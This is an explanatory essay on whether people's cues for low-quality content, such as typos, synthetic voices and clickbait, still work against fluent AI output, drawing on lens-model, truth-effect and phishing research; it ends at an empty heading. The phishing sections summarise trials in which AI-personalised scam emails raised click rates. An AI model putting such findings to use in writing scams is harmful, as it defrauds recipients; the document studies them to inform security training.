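# Do people's learned cues for low-quality content still work when AI output is fluent?

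## What is a learned cue, and when has it stopped working?

A learned cue is a surface feature from which people infer something they cannot see directly, such as whether a text is accurate or was made with any care. Spelling mistakes, a flat synthetic voice, a malformed hand and a sensational title are all cues for low-quality content, meaning content that is careless, empty or misleading, whether a person or AI made it. People learn these cues from experience and save time by using them. For example, a viewer can drop a video after five seconds instead of watching all of it and checking its claims. Generative AI, software that produces text, speech, images and video on request, can now remove many of these features at almost no cost.

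A viewer might skip a video about the war in Ukraine because the narrator sounds robotic and the title is lurid. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of 26 channels in English and Russian with close to two million subscribers. Synthetic voices narrated most of the videos, some banners contained garbled lettering, and at least one channel had left a chatbot's suggestions for further edits in its video descriptions. On January 2, 2026, one of the channels, Expert News, reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the Ukrainian port in Mykolaiv. The destruction never happened, so a viewer who skipped the video lost nothing. But the network also summarized real events with the same production quality and framing, and the viewer would have skipped those summaries too. The robotic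 voice was a fair sign of a careless source, but it didn't help viewers tell which of the network's reports were true.

### The lens model

The standard model of such inferences is the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. It has three parts: a hidden property, the visible cues that go with it, and the judgment a person forms from those cues. Unkelbach and Greifeneder illustrate it with depth perception in *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*. The image on the retina is flat, so people have to infer distance. An object that hides part of another is always the nearer of the two, so overlap is a perfect cue. Distant surfaces also look denser in texture, but other things affect texture too, so that cue is only probably right.

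Two links hold the model together. Cue validity is how strongly a cue is in fact associated with the hidden property, in a given environment at a given time. Cue use is the weight a person gives the cue. Ideally the weight follows the validity, but often it does not: as Unkelbach and Greifeneder point out, some institutions treat test scores as the only cue to intelligence and others disregard them completely. (Their own interest is in processing fluency, the felt ease of reading or hearing something, which people also use as a cue.)

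The model has a mathematical form. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, used it to pool results from 259 judgment tasks:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

Here r_a is achievement, the correlation between a person's judgments and the truth. R_e measures how well the cues together predict the truth. G measures how closely the person's weighting of the cues matches the weighting that predicts best, and R_s measures how consistently the person applies their own weighting. C accounts for whatever a weighted sum of the listed cues leaves out, and the second term disappears when C is zero. On average, G was 0.81, R_e was 0.79, R_s was 0.80 and achievement was 0.55. Because G, R_e and R_s are multiplied, a low value for any of them limits their product. If R_e fell to 0.2, C were zero and people went on judging exactly as before, achievement would drop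 to about 0.13.

Karelaia and Hogarth also found that neither G nor R_s correlated with R_e. People weighted cues about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones. This suggests that skill at using cues does little to keep judgments accurate once the cues become unreliable, although the finding comes from comparing different tasks, not from following one task as its cues got worse.

### Weak cues and misused cues

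Judgment can fail because cues have lost their validity or because people use valid cues wrongly. Lie detection fails mostly because the cues are weak. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a series of four meta-analyses, compared the behavior that makes people seem deceptive with the behavior that accompanies actual deception and found that the two matched closely. People rarely relied on the wrong cues, but liars and truth-tellers behave too much alike for the right ones to help much. Telling lie-catchers which cues are valid therefore does little good.

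People can misread cues that are useful for telling artificial faces from real ones. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed 124 white American adults pictures of white faces, half of them photographs and half generated by StyleGAN2, an older image generator. Participants judged 66% of the artificial faces to be human, compared with 51% of the real ones. Another 610 people, unaware that any of the faces were artificial, rated them on 14 attributes such as symmetry and familiarity. Using only these ratings, a machine-learning classifier sorted the faces with 94% accuracy. But participants had interpreted some of these cues the wrong way round. They took good proportions and familiarity as signs of a real person, although the artificial faces looked better proportioned and more familiar than the real ones.

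Training could in principle correct an error like that, but perhaps not for long. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, a later study, used faces from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, and found the opposite pattern, with people judging real faces to be real more often than synthetic ones. It also used a racially mixed set of faces, so the newer generator may not fully explain the difference. Still, the contrast is a reason to specify the generator and date in any claim about which cues reveal a synthetic face.

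### Made by AI, false, or low-quality

A robotic voice might lead a viewer to conclude that AI made the video, that its claims are false, or that it is not worth watching. These are separate properties that the viewer can't observe directly, and a cue can predict one without predicting another.

Much AI-made political content is not meant to deceive. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, classified 70 deepfakes (synthetic or manipulated depictions of real people) from the 2024 US presidential election and found that 78.3% were openly unrealistic, such as politicians shown as superheroes or film villains. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* found that, in a separate collection of 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections, half were not deceptive.

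People can spread falsehoods without AI. Bruce Schneier, a public-policy lecturer quoted in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, said AI did not drive two of the major false narratives of the 2024 US campaign, about pet-eating and federal hurricane relief. The study of 78 cases also found that content similar to each of its 39 deceptive items would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, according to the US magazine Reason. One video in the collection featured a hired actor and used no AI.

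A video can be low quality and waste the viewer's time even if every sentence in it is accurate. 404 Media's *AI Generated 'Boring History' Videos Are Flooding YouTube* describes a two-hour video on medieval peasants, with 2.3 million views, whose AI narrator broke into a long mechanical shriek partway through. It also reports the complaint that such videos repeat what is already on the internet and leave the audience with "a very simplified version of the past".

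People mix the three properties together in everyday use. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, analyzed 516 Reddit posts and comments about "AI slop", the popular term for low-quality AI-generated content. Visible defects such as merged bodies and misspelled signs came up most often, in 108 coded passages. Factual distortion came up in 39, and in 35 people objected to the content's origin, some simply because a machine had made it. Other users defended particular clips as "high-quality AI slop", or argued that work combining AI output with serious human effort did not deserve the label. The sample shows a range of meanings, but the counts are weak evidence about the wider public because everyone in it had already chosen to write about slop.

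Suspicion of AI is also associated with lower trust. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), 64% of participants said they had judged posts partly by whether they sounded like AI. These participants rated AI-altered posts as slightly less trustworthy than human-written ones, while those who said they hadn't used this cue rated them slightly more trustworthy. The correlations were small (about −0.18 for trustworthiness in the suspicious group), and because the researchers did not manipulate suspicion, the study cannot show that it lowered the ratings. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) found that participants believed human-made posts more than AI-made ones, and were more willing to share them, whether the posts were real or fake. People who judge whether a post is true by whether it sounds human will therefore accept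 false posts made by humans.

### Production flaws and attention devices

The viewer in the opening example reacted to a robotic voice and a lurid title. The voice is a production flaw, meaning a defect the maker did not want, while the title is an attention device, meaning a feature the maker uses on purpose to win clicks or belief. Clickbait is the most familiar attention device. *Baitradar* (2025), a paper on detecting it automatically, defines clickbait on YouTube as an attractive title and thumbnail that the video does not live up to.

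This difference suggests that production flaws should disappear as generators improve, while attention devices should last as long as producers profit from them. A producer who switches to a newer voice model, for example, gets a better voice without any extra care or skill. This hypothesis can be checked against the evidence on each cue.

Early evidence suggests that visible flaws are becoming a less reliable cue, while the incentive to make low-quality content remains. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of research on how people look at synthetic media, found that such media became harder to identify as it grew more realistic and had fewer visible anomalies. RTTNews' *Study Finds Over 20% Of Videos Shown To New YouTube Users* reported an estimate by the video-editing company Kapwing that 278 channels producing only AI slop together earn about $117 million a year. The Decoder,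 a technology news site, describes a Pakistani channel that already drew millions of views with authentic footage before the AI boom. It now posts AI-generated videos of floods on similar themes, still appealing to pity with titles like "Poor People, Poor Family".

Some features fit the scheme badly. DFRLab found chatbot suggestions left in video descriptions. These are a production flaw, but they appear because the producer pasted text without reading it, and a more capable chatbot would not necessarily prevent that. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants sometimes deliberately make their use of AI obvious to limit legal and reputational consequences. Such signs should remain as generators improve, because the people who make the content want them there.

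A feature can also remain common after it stops working as a cue. Sensational titles, for example, would lose their validity as a cue for low quality if careful publishers used them as often as careless ones.

### Discrimination and response bias

Judging whether a cue still works is easier if we separate discrimination from response bias, which a simple accuracy score mixes together. Discrimination is the ability to tell two kinds of item apart. Response bias is a tendency to favor one answer regardless of the item. For example, someone who calls every video fake will catch every fake but has no discrimination.

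Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, give an example from university teaching. Higham moved from Canada, where essays averaged about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. He re-marked his first batch, aiming for an average of about 62%. His opinion of the essays had not changed, but he had raised the standard for each mark.

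Signal detection theory puts numbers on the distinction. Suppose that a reader has to pick out junk. The hit rate is the share of junk that the reader calls junk, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reader calls junk. Discrimination is then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations: z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. When the two rates are equal, d' is 0 and the reader is guessing. A negative d' means that the reader does tell the items apart but attaches the labels the wrong way round, as Miller and colleagues' participants did with a d' of −0.49.

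*Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) pooled lie-detection results from 24,483 judges, who correctly classified 47% of lies and 61% of truths. They therefore mistook 39% of truths for lies (the false-alarm rate), and these averages give a d' of only about 0.2. They scored higher on truths because of response bias. Given equal numbers of lies and truths, they would answer "truth" 57% of the time.

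More caution does not make people better at telling true content from false. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, describe a study in which American partisans distinguished true from false political information well when asked whether it was true. When asked whether they would share it, they did no better than chance, although they were much more reluctant to share than to believe. This matters for evaluating warnings about misleading content, because people who reject more falsehoods after a warning may just be rejecting more of everything.

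### A worked example: typos

In an invented set of 1,000 items, 500 are junk and 500 are sound. Typos appear in 40% of the junk items (200) and 5% of the sound ones (25). Of the 225 items with a typo, 200 are therefore junk (89%), compared with 300 of the 775 items without one (39%). A reader who calls an item junk exactly when it contains a typo has a hit rate of 40%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a d' of about 1.4.

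Now suppose AI cleans up four fifths of the junk and the sound items stay the same, so typos remain in 8% of the junk. The table shows this case and two others in which honest writers respond differently.

| Situation | Typos in junk | Typos in sound items | Chance of junk if typo | Chance of junk if no typo | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% | 1.39 |
| AI cleans four fifths of the junk | 8% | 5% | 62% | 49% | 0.24 |
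| AI cleans four fifths of everything | 8% | 1% | 89% | 48% | 0.92 |
| AI cleans 95% of the junk, honest writers abstain | 2% | 5% | 29% | 51% | −0.41 |

In the second row, a typo is still mildly informative. The bigger practical change is in the clean items, which now make up 935 of the 1,000. Before AI, clean text lowered the chance of junk from 50% to 39%. Now it lowers it only to 49%, so readers can no longer take tidy prose as a sign of quality.

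When junk becomes easier to produce, an item without typos can become more likely to be junk even if d' stays the same. If the amount of junk doubled to 1,000 items while its typo rate stayed at 8%, an item without typos would be junk 66% of the time. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate would not change, because each describes only one group of items, so d' would still be 0.24.

When honest writers use AI as well, 89% of the items that contain a typo are junk, the same as before AI. But only 45 items in 1,000 now contain one, down from 225, and the other 955 are split almost evenly between junk and honest work. The recovery of d' to 0.92 therefore overstates how useful the cue is. A reader who followed the typo rule would judge 53.5% of all items correctly, down from 67.5% before AI. If honest writers avoid AI while nearly all junk passes through it, the cue reverses, and a typo becomes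 weak evidence that a careful person wrote the text.

Signs of a human author can become less reliable in the same way. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), readers often took emotion in health advice as evidence that a person had written it, and AI-generated diabetes advice that contained emotion misled them. As more such text circulates, emotion could become less informative even in advice that a person did write. The paper raises this risk but did not measure it.

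## Why does easily processed content seem true, and can people unlearn this?

When AI removes the typos, clumsy phrasing or flat voice from low-quality content, it removes a warning sign and also increases the content's processing fluency, which is how easy it feels to read or hear. People tend to judge repeated or easily processed statements as more likely to be true, a tendency called the truth effect. Fluency could therefore make low-quality content more credible, in addition to the credibility it gains from having fewer visible flaws.

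### From ease to belief

The standard explanation is that people feel that a text is easy or hard to process, attribute that feeling to the text's content, and take it as a sign that the content is true or false. In *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, Schwarz (2018) explains how the last two steps can mislead people.

People struggle to tell why a text feels easy or hard to read because the feeling is much the same whatever causes it. A text might be hard to follow because its arguments are incoherent, the reader is tired or the lighting is poor, and people notice the difficulty more readily than its cause. Schwarz describes an experiment in which people expected an exercise routine to be more demanding when the instructions were in a hard-to-read font. Once people realize that the font is causing the difficulty, the difficulty stops affecting their judgment of the content.

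How people interpret ease of processing depends on the question they are trying to answer. If a word is easy to process, they take that as a sign that they have seen it before when asked whether they have, and as a sign of visual clarity when asked how clearly it appeared on the screen. Difficulty can even count in a text's favor, as when readers take dense scientific prose as a sign of expertise.

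To judge whether a claim is true, people consider things like whether others believe it and whether it fits what they already know. Instead of checking either properly, they can rely on how easily they process the claim. For example, people hear widely shared opinions often, so an opinion that feels familiar seems popular. In a study that Schwarz reports, participants watched a group discussion and estimated what percentage of people would share an opinion voiced in it. They estimated 57% after hearing it once, 72% after hearing it from three different speakers, and 67% after hearing one speaker repeat it three times, even though the repetition gave them no more evidence of agreement than hearing that speaker once.

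In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether ease of reading could make statements seem true without repetition. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and the others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Participants called the harder statements true about as often as if they were guessing, and the easier ones more often, even though the colors had nothing to do with geography.

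*The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) reports a small effect of visual ease, d = 0.13. Here d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and 0.2 conventionally counts as small. Other experiments on visual ease listed in the paper found effects from 0.12 to 1.65, so the size in a new setting is hard to predict.

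### How large is the truth effect?

Most research on the truth effect uses repetition, which makes a statement easier to process the second time. Participants typically read a set of obscure claims, do something else for a while, and then rate the truth of a mixture of old and new claims. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated an effect of 0.37, on nearly the same scale as d, after correcting for small studies with weak results that seemed to be missing from the literature.

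Repetition increased the perceived truth of false statements (0.33) about as much as that of true ones (0.46), and the difference was not statistically reliable. Repetition therefore mostly biases people towards answering "true" and does little to help them tell true statements from false ones. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026), which modeled response times, also found this bias and found that people read repeated items faster.

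The average comes mainly from trivia that researchers chose because hardly anyone would know the answers. For news headlines, Ye and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.17. They suggest that the headlines were less ambiguous than the trivia, or that the look of a social media post makes readers more careful. Either explanation would limit how far the trivia results apply to a news feed.

We also can't infer much about a particular person from the average. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, tested 166 people twice, about a week apart, and found that the size of a person's truth effect in the first session barely predicted its size in the second. They attribute this mostly to the standard method, which measures individuals imprecisely. A test of this kind therefore can't reliably identify the readers most likely to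 be misled by fluent content.

The effect of ease also depends on its source. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) varied how easy statements were to understand separately from how easy they were to see. They repeated some statements in different words, so that "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" came back as a sentence about the second place Gulliver visited, and they printed statements in high or low contrast. Repetition had more influence on how true the statements seemed, while contrast had more influence on how attractive they looked. If this holds for AI output, clear wording should make a false claim more believable than clean layout would. But the study made meaning easier to grasp by repeating it, so it did not test whether better writing has the same effect.

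### Teaching people that ease means falsehood

People may take ease of processing as a sign of truth because they have learned that the two go together. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) proposed this account, which treats fluency as a cue in Brunswik's sense. The cue plausibly has some validity. People mostly say what they believe, and a fact has one true version but many possible false ones, so people should encounter the true version more often than any single false one and come to process it more easily. If people learned the connection from their environment, an environment where easily processed statements tended to be false should teach them the opposite.

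Unkelbach had already shown something similar for memory in *The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency* (2006). People usually judge easily processed items to be "old", meaning seen before. After training in which "old" was the right answer for items that were hard to process, participants were more likely to call such items old.

The 2007 experiments applied the method to truth. In the training phase, participants judged statements that were obviously true or false, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and learned after each one whether they were right. The true statements always appeared in faint print and the false ones in clear print. Participants then judged obscure statements without feedback, and they called the faint ones true more often than the clear ones. In another experiment, Unkelbach trained people with print contrast and then tested them with repetition. New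 statements now seemed truer to them than repeated ones, which suggested that they had learned to associate ease of processing in general with falsehood.

In *When Fluency Signals Truth*, Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014) asked whether people also learn how much to trust ease of reading. Participants in Unkelbach's training could answer from what they already knew, so Scholl and colleagues used obscure statements and made up the feedback. For one group, the feedback always marked statements in clear print as true and those in faint print as false. For the other group, the feedback was unrelated to the print.

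In the first experiment, with 88 students, the share of answers that followed the clear-means-true rule rose from 52% to 58% in the group whose feedback confirmed it. In the other group, it fell from 48% to 46%. A second experiment added 30 statements without feedback, and the first group still followed the rule more often (62% against 53%). In a fourth experiment, what participants had learned about print contrast carried over to letter spacing and upside-down text (61% against 47%).

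These results are better evidence that people can learn to rely on ease than that they can stop. The group with uninformative feedback answered at about chance level from the start, so there was little reliance on ease for the feedback to reduce. Scholl and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether these participants had learned to ignore ease or had never learned to use it.

### Where the reversal fails

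Silva and colleagues repeated Unkelbach's training with 45 students and added a group trained with repetition instead of print contrast. In the training phase, this group had already read every false statement, while every true statement was new. These students answered the training questions almost perfectly, but when they later judged obscure statements, they still called more of the repeated ones true (62%, against 54% of the new ones). The group trained with print contrast did show a reversal, calling 51% of the faint statements true and 46% of the clear ones.

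In a second experiment, Silva and colleagues trained 47 students with print contrast only and then varied contrast and repetition together. The table shows the share of statements each group called true in the final test, averaged from the rates in the paper.

| Lesson in training | Clear print | Faint print | Repeated | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear print means true | 58% | 53% | 59% | 52% |
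| Clear print means false | 62% | 69% | 74% | 57% |

Students who had learned to associate clear print with false statements applied that lesson to print, but they still treated repetition as a sign of truth. The repetition effect was larger in this group than in the other.

Unkelbach found that the learning did transfer, but used a different test. Only repetition varied in the final phase, so participants could not apply what they had learned to any other kind of ease. Silva and colleagues' participants saw both kinds side by side and distinguished between them. Real content is more like Silva and colleagues' test, since a post can be well written, familiar and badly laid out at once. Someone who learns to distrust one kind of ease may therefore still trust another.

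Silva and colleagues also doubt that training erases the old association. Training may instead add a second interpretation that people use in the setting where they learned it, while the old one remains available elsewhere. None of these experiments tested participants in a different setting or weeks later, so they can't rule this out.

The training also gave people far more informative feedback than everyday life does. Participants in both of Silva and colleagues' experiments received 60 verdicts in a row, each within moments of their answer, and the cue predicted the truth perfectly. If someone read 100 posts a day and found out each day whether one of them was true, collecting 60 verdicts would take two months. Many would arrive long after the reader had forgotten how the post was written, and polished posts would be false only some of the time. The laboratory reversals show that people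 can reinterpret ease of processing, but give little reason to expect this to happen through ordinary browsing.

### Instructions instead of feedback

People can also change how they interpret ease of processing when someone tells them to. In *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect*, Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) showed students a list of statements and later mixed these with new ones. Students told nothing about the first list called about 74% of its neutral statements true, compared with 39% of the new ones. Students told that everything on the first list was false called only 17% of its statements true, compared with 58% of the new ones.

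The instruction worked without any training, but it was unusually specific. Students needed only to recognize a statement to know the right answer, so they could have followed the instruction without changing how they interpreted ease of processing. Unkelbach and colleagues compare the feeling of truth to the depth people see in two converging lines on paper. People still see the depth when they know the page is flat, but they don't have to act on it. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, likewise concluded that repetition automatically makes statements easier to process, but that how people use that ease can change.

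General warnings have much less effect. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies with and without a warning that some statements might be false, whether the warning came before the first reading or before the final judgment. By contrast, feedback that particular statements were false made people rate them as less true than new statements, although this result rests on only nine estimates.

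Judging whether a claim is true when first reading it also helps. The truth effect was only 0.10 when participants had to rate the truth of statements the first time they saw them, compared with 0.47 when they just read or listened. The benefit seems to fade after about two days. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*, also found that the effect disappeared when people focused on accuracy. Without that focus, it appeared whether participants encountered few advertisements or many, so a setting full of untrustworthy content did not by itself stop people from taking familiarity as a sign of truth.

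### Clear sound and foreign accents

Poor sound can make a speaker less convincing even when every word is audible. Newman and Schwarz (2018), in *Good Sound, Good Research*, played people recordings of conference talks and radio interviews with scientists, in either good or poor audio quality. The words were identical, but listeners thought less of both the research and the researcher when the sound was poor.

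Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025), in *Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment*, altered recordings of short passages, such as job application essays, to imitate different microphones, and checked that listeners could still make out the words. A tinny sound lowered ratings of the speaker's intelligence, credibility and suitability for a job, both for human speakers and for obviously computer-generated voices. The result for computer-generated voices makes this study one of the more direct pieces of evidence about synthetic media. It suggests that a producer who replaces a tinny synthetic voice with a clear one should gain some credibility, even among listeners who know the voice is artificial.

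Both studies mainly measured opinions of speakers and their work, not belief in a particular claim. Poor sound might also have lowered those opinions by suggesting that the speaker was careless or badly equipped, rather than by making the speech harder to process. Walter-Terrill and colleagues made this less likely by imitating equipment faults, but listeners could still have blamed the speaker for the equipment.

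Evidence that accents affect belief through fluency is weaker. In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) had native and non-native English speakers read out trivia statements. The researchers supplied the statements so that prejudice about the speakers' knowledge would not affect the ratings. Listeners still judged the statements less likely to be true when the speaker had a foreign accent. In a second experiment, listeners who were told about the effect corrected for mild accents but not for heavy ones.

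Schwarz cites the effect of a speaker's accent on credibility as an example of fluency affecting belief, but later attempts to find the effect have failed. *Foreign Accent Does Not Influence Cognitive Judgments* (Souza and Markman, 2013) reported null results, and Stocker (2017) found no effect of accent on credibility in Switzerland. The effect is therefore too uncertain to support a prediction that AI voices with a standard accent will make false claims more believable. Listeners also use accents to infer a speaker's background, so even a reliable effect might not come from ease of processing.

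### Does difficulty make people think harder?

If ease encourages people to accept what they read, difficulty might make them stop and think. Fluent AI text would then also do harm by removing the difficulty that prompts readers to check. Schwarz describes an experiment based on the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although the biblical figure was Noah. When the question was in an easy-to-read font, 88% of participants missed the error, compared with 52% when the font was hard to read, perhaps because the name Moses then felt less familiar.

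In the better-known study, *Overcoming Intuition*, Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) gave 40 students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the students who read the puzzles in an ordinary font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a font that was hard to read.

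Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect of hard-to-read fonts on the number of correct answers. They also found no benefit for people of high or low ability, or in any particular setting. People took slightly longer with the hard-to-read fonts, but the extra time did not lead to better reasoning.

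The pooled result deserves much more weight than one experiment with 40 students. It does not directly test the Moses question, which requires people to notice a wrong name rather than work out a sum, but it casts doubt on a general link between difficulty and careful thought. So there is no good reason to leave typos or awkward phrasing in a text to keep readers alert. Fluent AI text could also raise belief without making anyone think less carefully, because the truth effect does not depend on a loss of analytic effort.

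### From trivia statements to AI answers

Few of these experiments used AI text. The closest evidence is about the length of AI answers. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), participants estimated how likely a chatbot's answers were to be correct. They were more confident when the explanations were longer, even when the added length did not make the answers more accurate.

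This shows that a surface feature of AI answers can raise trust without good reason, but length is different from fluency. A longer explanation takes more effort to read. It might persuade people because it appears to contain more reasons, or because they assume that a chatbot that says more knows more. To isolate fluency, researchers would have to vary how easily the text reads while keeping its claims, reasons and length the same. They would also have to control whether readers think AI wrote it, because readers who suspect AI tend to trust the text less.

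The prediction that fluent AI prose makes false claims more believable is therefore an extrapolation. It is plausible because color contrast, repetition and audio quality have all affected people's judgments without changing what a message says. The size of the effect is much harder to predict, because color contrast is a crude substitute for good writing and most of the larger experiments used repetition. AI can also supply repetition by producing many versions of the same claim. Ye and colleagues found no sign that the truth effect was weaker when the second version used different wording, although only 16 of their 366 estimates tested this. There may thus be better evidence that AI could make false claims more believable by repeating them in different words than by writing them fluently.

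The effect of polish may also shrink as polish becomes common. Schwarz notes that ease has more influence when it changes from one item to the next than when it stays constant. So a smooth post should gain more credibility among clumsy ones than in a feed where everything reads smoothly. Evidence on repetition weakly supports this. Ye and colleagues estimated that repetition had an effect of 0.38 when each person judged both repeated and new statements, and 0.17 when separate groups judged them. But the second figure comes from only five estimates, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

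## Do spelling mistakes and awkward writing still give junk text away?

Security advice has long included checking for spelling mistakes in phishing emails, which fraudsters send while posing as a trusted sender to get a click, a payment or a password. Phishing provides unusually practical evidence about this cue because researchers can send people imitation scams and count the clicks. Other studies ask people whether a person or AI wrote a text, which is a separate question from whether they would fall for a scam.

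### What mistakes were worth before AI

Even before AI, mistakes could justify suspicion of an email, but their absence didn't mean it was safe. In 2011, Blythe, Petrie and Clark noted in *F for fake* that people were usually advised to look for poor spelling and grammar, but found that many emails in a phishing archive had no obvious mistakes. The emails also often used convincing logos and letterheads. The 224 people in their online survey detected phishing about 80% of the time, but did significantly worse when the email had a logo.

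How reliably mistakes indicate junk also depends on how often honest senders make them. Axios' *AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard to catch* (2025) quotes Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos as saying that "Real messages have some grammatical errors because people are bad at writing". He added that ChatGPT never gets it wrong. If scammers use AI and honest senders don't, a mistake becomes weak evidence that the sender is honest, as in the last row of the worked example on typos.

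Spelling mistakes and awkward writing probably helped people spot scams most in languages that few scammers could write. Rachel Tobac, an ethical hacker, told Axios about an Icelandic client who is now worried about phishing. The client had never worried before because only about 350,000 people speak Icelandic comfortably. Icelandic readers may therefore lose more protection than English readers, who already received plenty of well-written scams.

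### How much junk has AI cleaned up?

Experts warned early that chatbots would remove the spelling mistakes and awkward writing that give junk text away. Datek's *AI chatbots making it harder to spot phishing emails, say experts* reports one such warning from 2023, the year the European police agency Europol issued an advisory on criminal uses of ChatGPT.

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda later estimated how much junk email AI was writing, using emails from February 2022 to April 2025. By the end of that period, AI wrote 51% of spam, according to ITdaily's *AI generates half of all spam in your inbox*. It wrote only 14% of the emails in "business email compromise", a type of fraud that usually targets a particular person in an organization, often with a request for money. Both figures depend on the accuracy of the software that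 the researchers trained to recognize AI-generated email.

TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* quotes researcher Wei Hao as saying that attackers primarily use AI to get past spam filters and to reduce typos and grammatical errors. The AI-written messages did not seem more urgent or emotionally manipulative than human-written ones. This fits the hypothesis that production flaws such as typos disappear as generators improve, while attention-getting devices such as urgency remain.

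The worked example shows roughly how such a change affects the cue. Suppose AI writes half of the junk without any typos, while the other half and all the sound items stay the same. Typos then appear in 20% of the junk instead of 40%, and d' falls from 1.39 to 0.80. An item with a typo is still junk 80% of the time. But an item without one is now junk 46% of the time, up from 39%, so the absence of typos is weaker evidence that an item is sound. The typo rates are invented, but the calculation shows that AI can write half of all spam without making typos useless as a cue.

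### Do AI-written scams get more clicks?

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, sent imitation phishing emails to 101 people, mostly recruited through universities. They divided participants into four groups and counted how many clicked on the link:

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam (control) | 12% |
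| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written and personalized by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

These results show that AI can run an effective scam, but they don't show that fluent wording made it effective. The AI searched the web for each person and then wrote about that person's work, while everyone in the expert group received the same invitation to join a research project. The control email started as real spam, which the researchers edited until email programs stopped blocking it, so it differed from the others in much more than its grammar. With only about 25 people in each group, the trial could also easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points between AI and the experts.

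Participants' explanations suggest that relevance mattered more than polish. In the 2024 preprint *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, about 40% of respondents in the AI groups said personalization made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. Respondents mentioned trustworthy presentation, which included spelling, grammar and layout, equally often for the AI and expert emails. The sender was the most common reason for suspicion.

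A much larger trial separates wording from personalization more clearly. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its regular security training. Among staff who received a generic, human-written email asking them to reset a password, 4.1% clicked. Among those who received a generic email written by OpenAI's GPT-4o inviting them to take a survey, 3.7% clicked, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

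Personalized emails did better. When AI models tailored the email to what they found about the recipient online, 10.0% clicked. When a researcher used the same information and spent seven minutes on each of 100 recipients, 24.2% clicked. The AI models were fairly small and ran on the researchers' own hardware, so a stronger model might have come closer to the human result.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalization almost triples the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect because the two groups of recipients weren't comparable. Personalized emails could go only to people with information about themselves online, while most recipients of generic emails had none. Among the few hundred people who had such information but got generic emails, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the email and how much information there was.

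Earlier trials also give little reason to think that AI wording beats good human wording. According to Czybik and colleagues' review of previous work, AI-written emails could match human-written ones in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a trial with 9,129 people at a university. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), a trial with 112 people, GPT-4's emails reached click rates of up to 44%, while emails that people wrote using psychological manipulation techniques reached up to 79%.

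All these comparisons test AI against competent human writers. Neither main trial tested the same message with and without mistakes, so they can't show how much good spelling increases clicks. AI may help a scammer who writes badly much more than one who writes well. The larger danger in these results is cheap AI personalization. Czybik and colleagues paid about three cents per email and recommend that security training include personalized attacks, which a lesson on spotting spelling mistakes would not help people recognize.

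### The rules people use to spot AI text

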